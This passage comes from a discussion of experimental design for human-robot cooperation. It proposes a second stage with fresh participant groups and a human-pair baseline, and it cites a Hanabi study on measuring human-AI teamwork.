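In a second stage, people would see the result of each handover and play again. Each robot would need a different group, because people would now react to what it does. This stage should also include pairs of people as a baseline. If strangers in some building meet each other only a third of the time, a robot that meets 40 per cent of them is doing well there, whichever model it assumes. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study with such a baseline, although the same 94 people played with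 every kind of partner, two rounds with another person and two with each of two agents.
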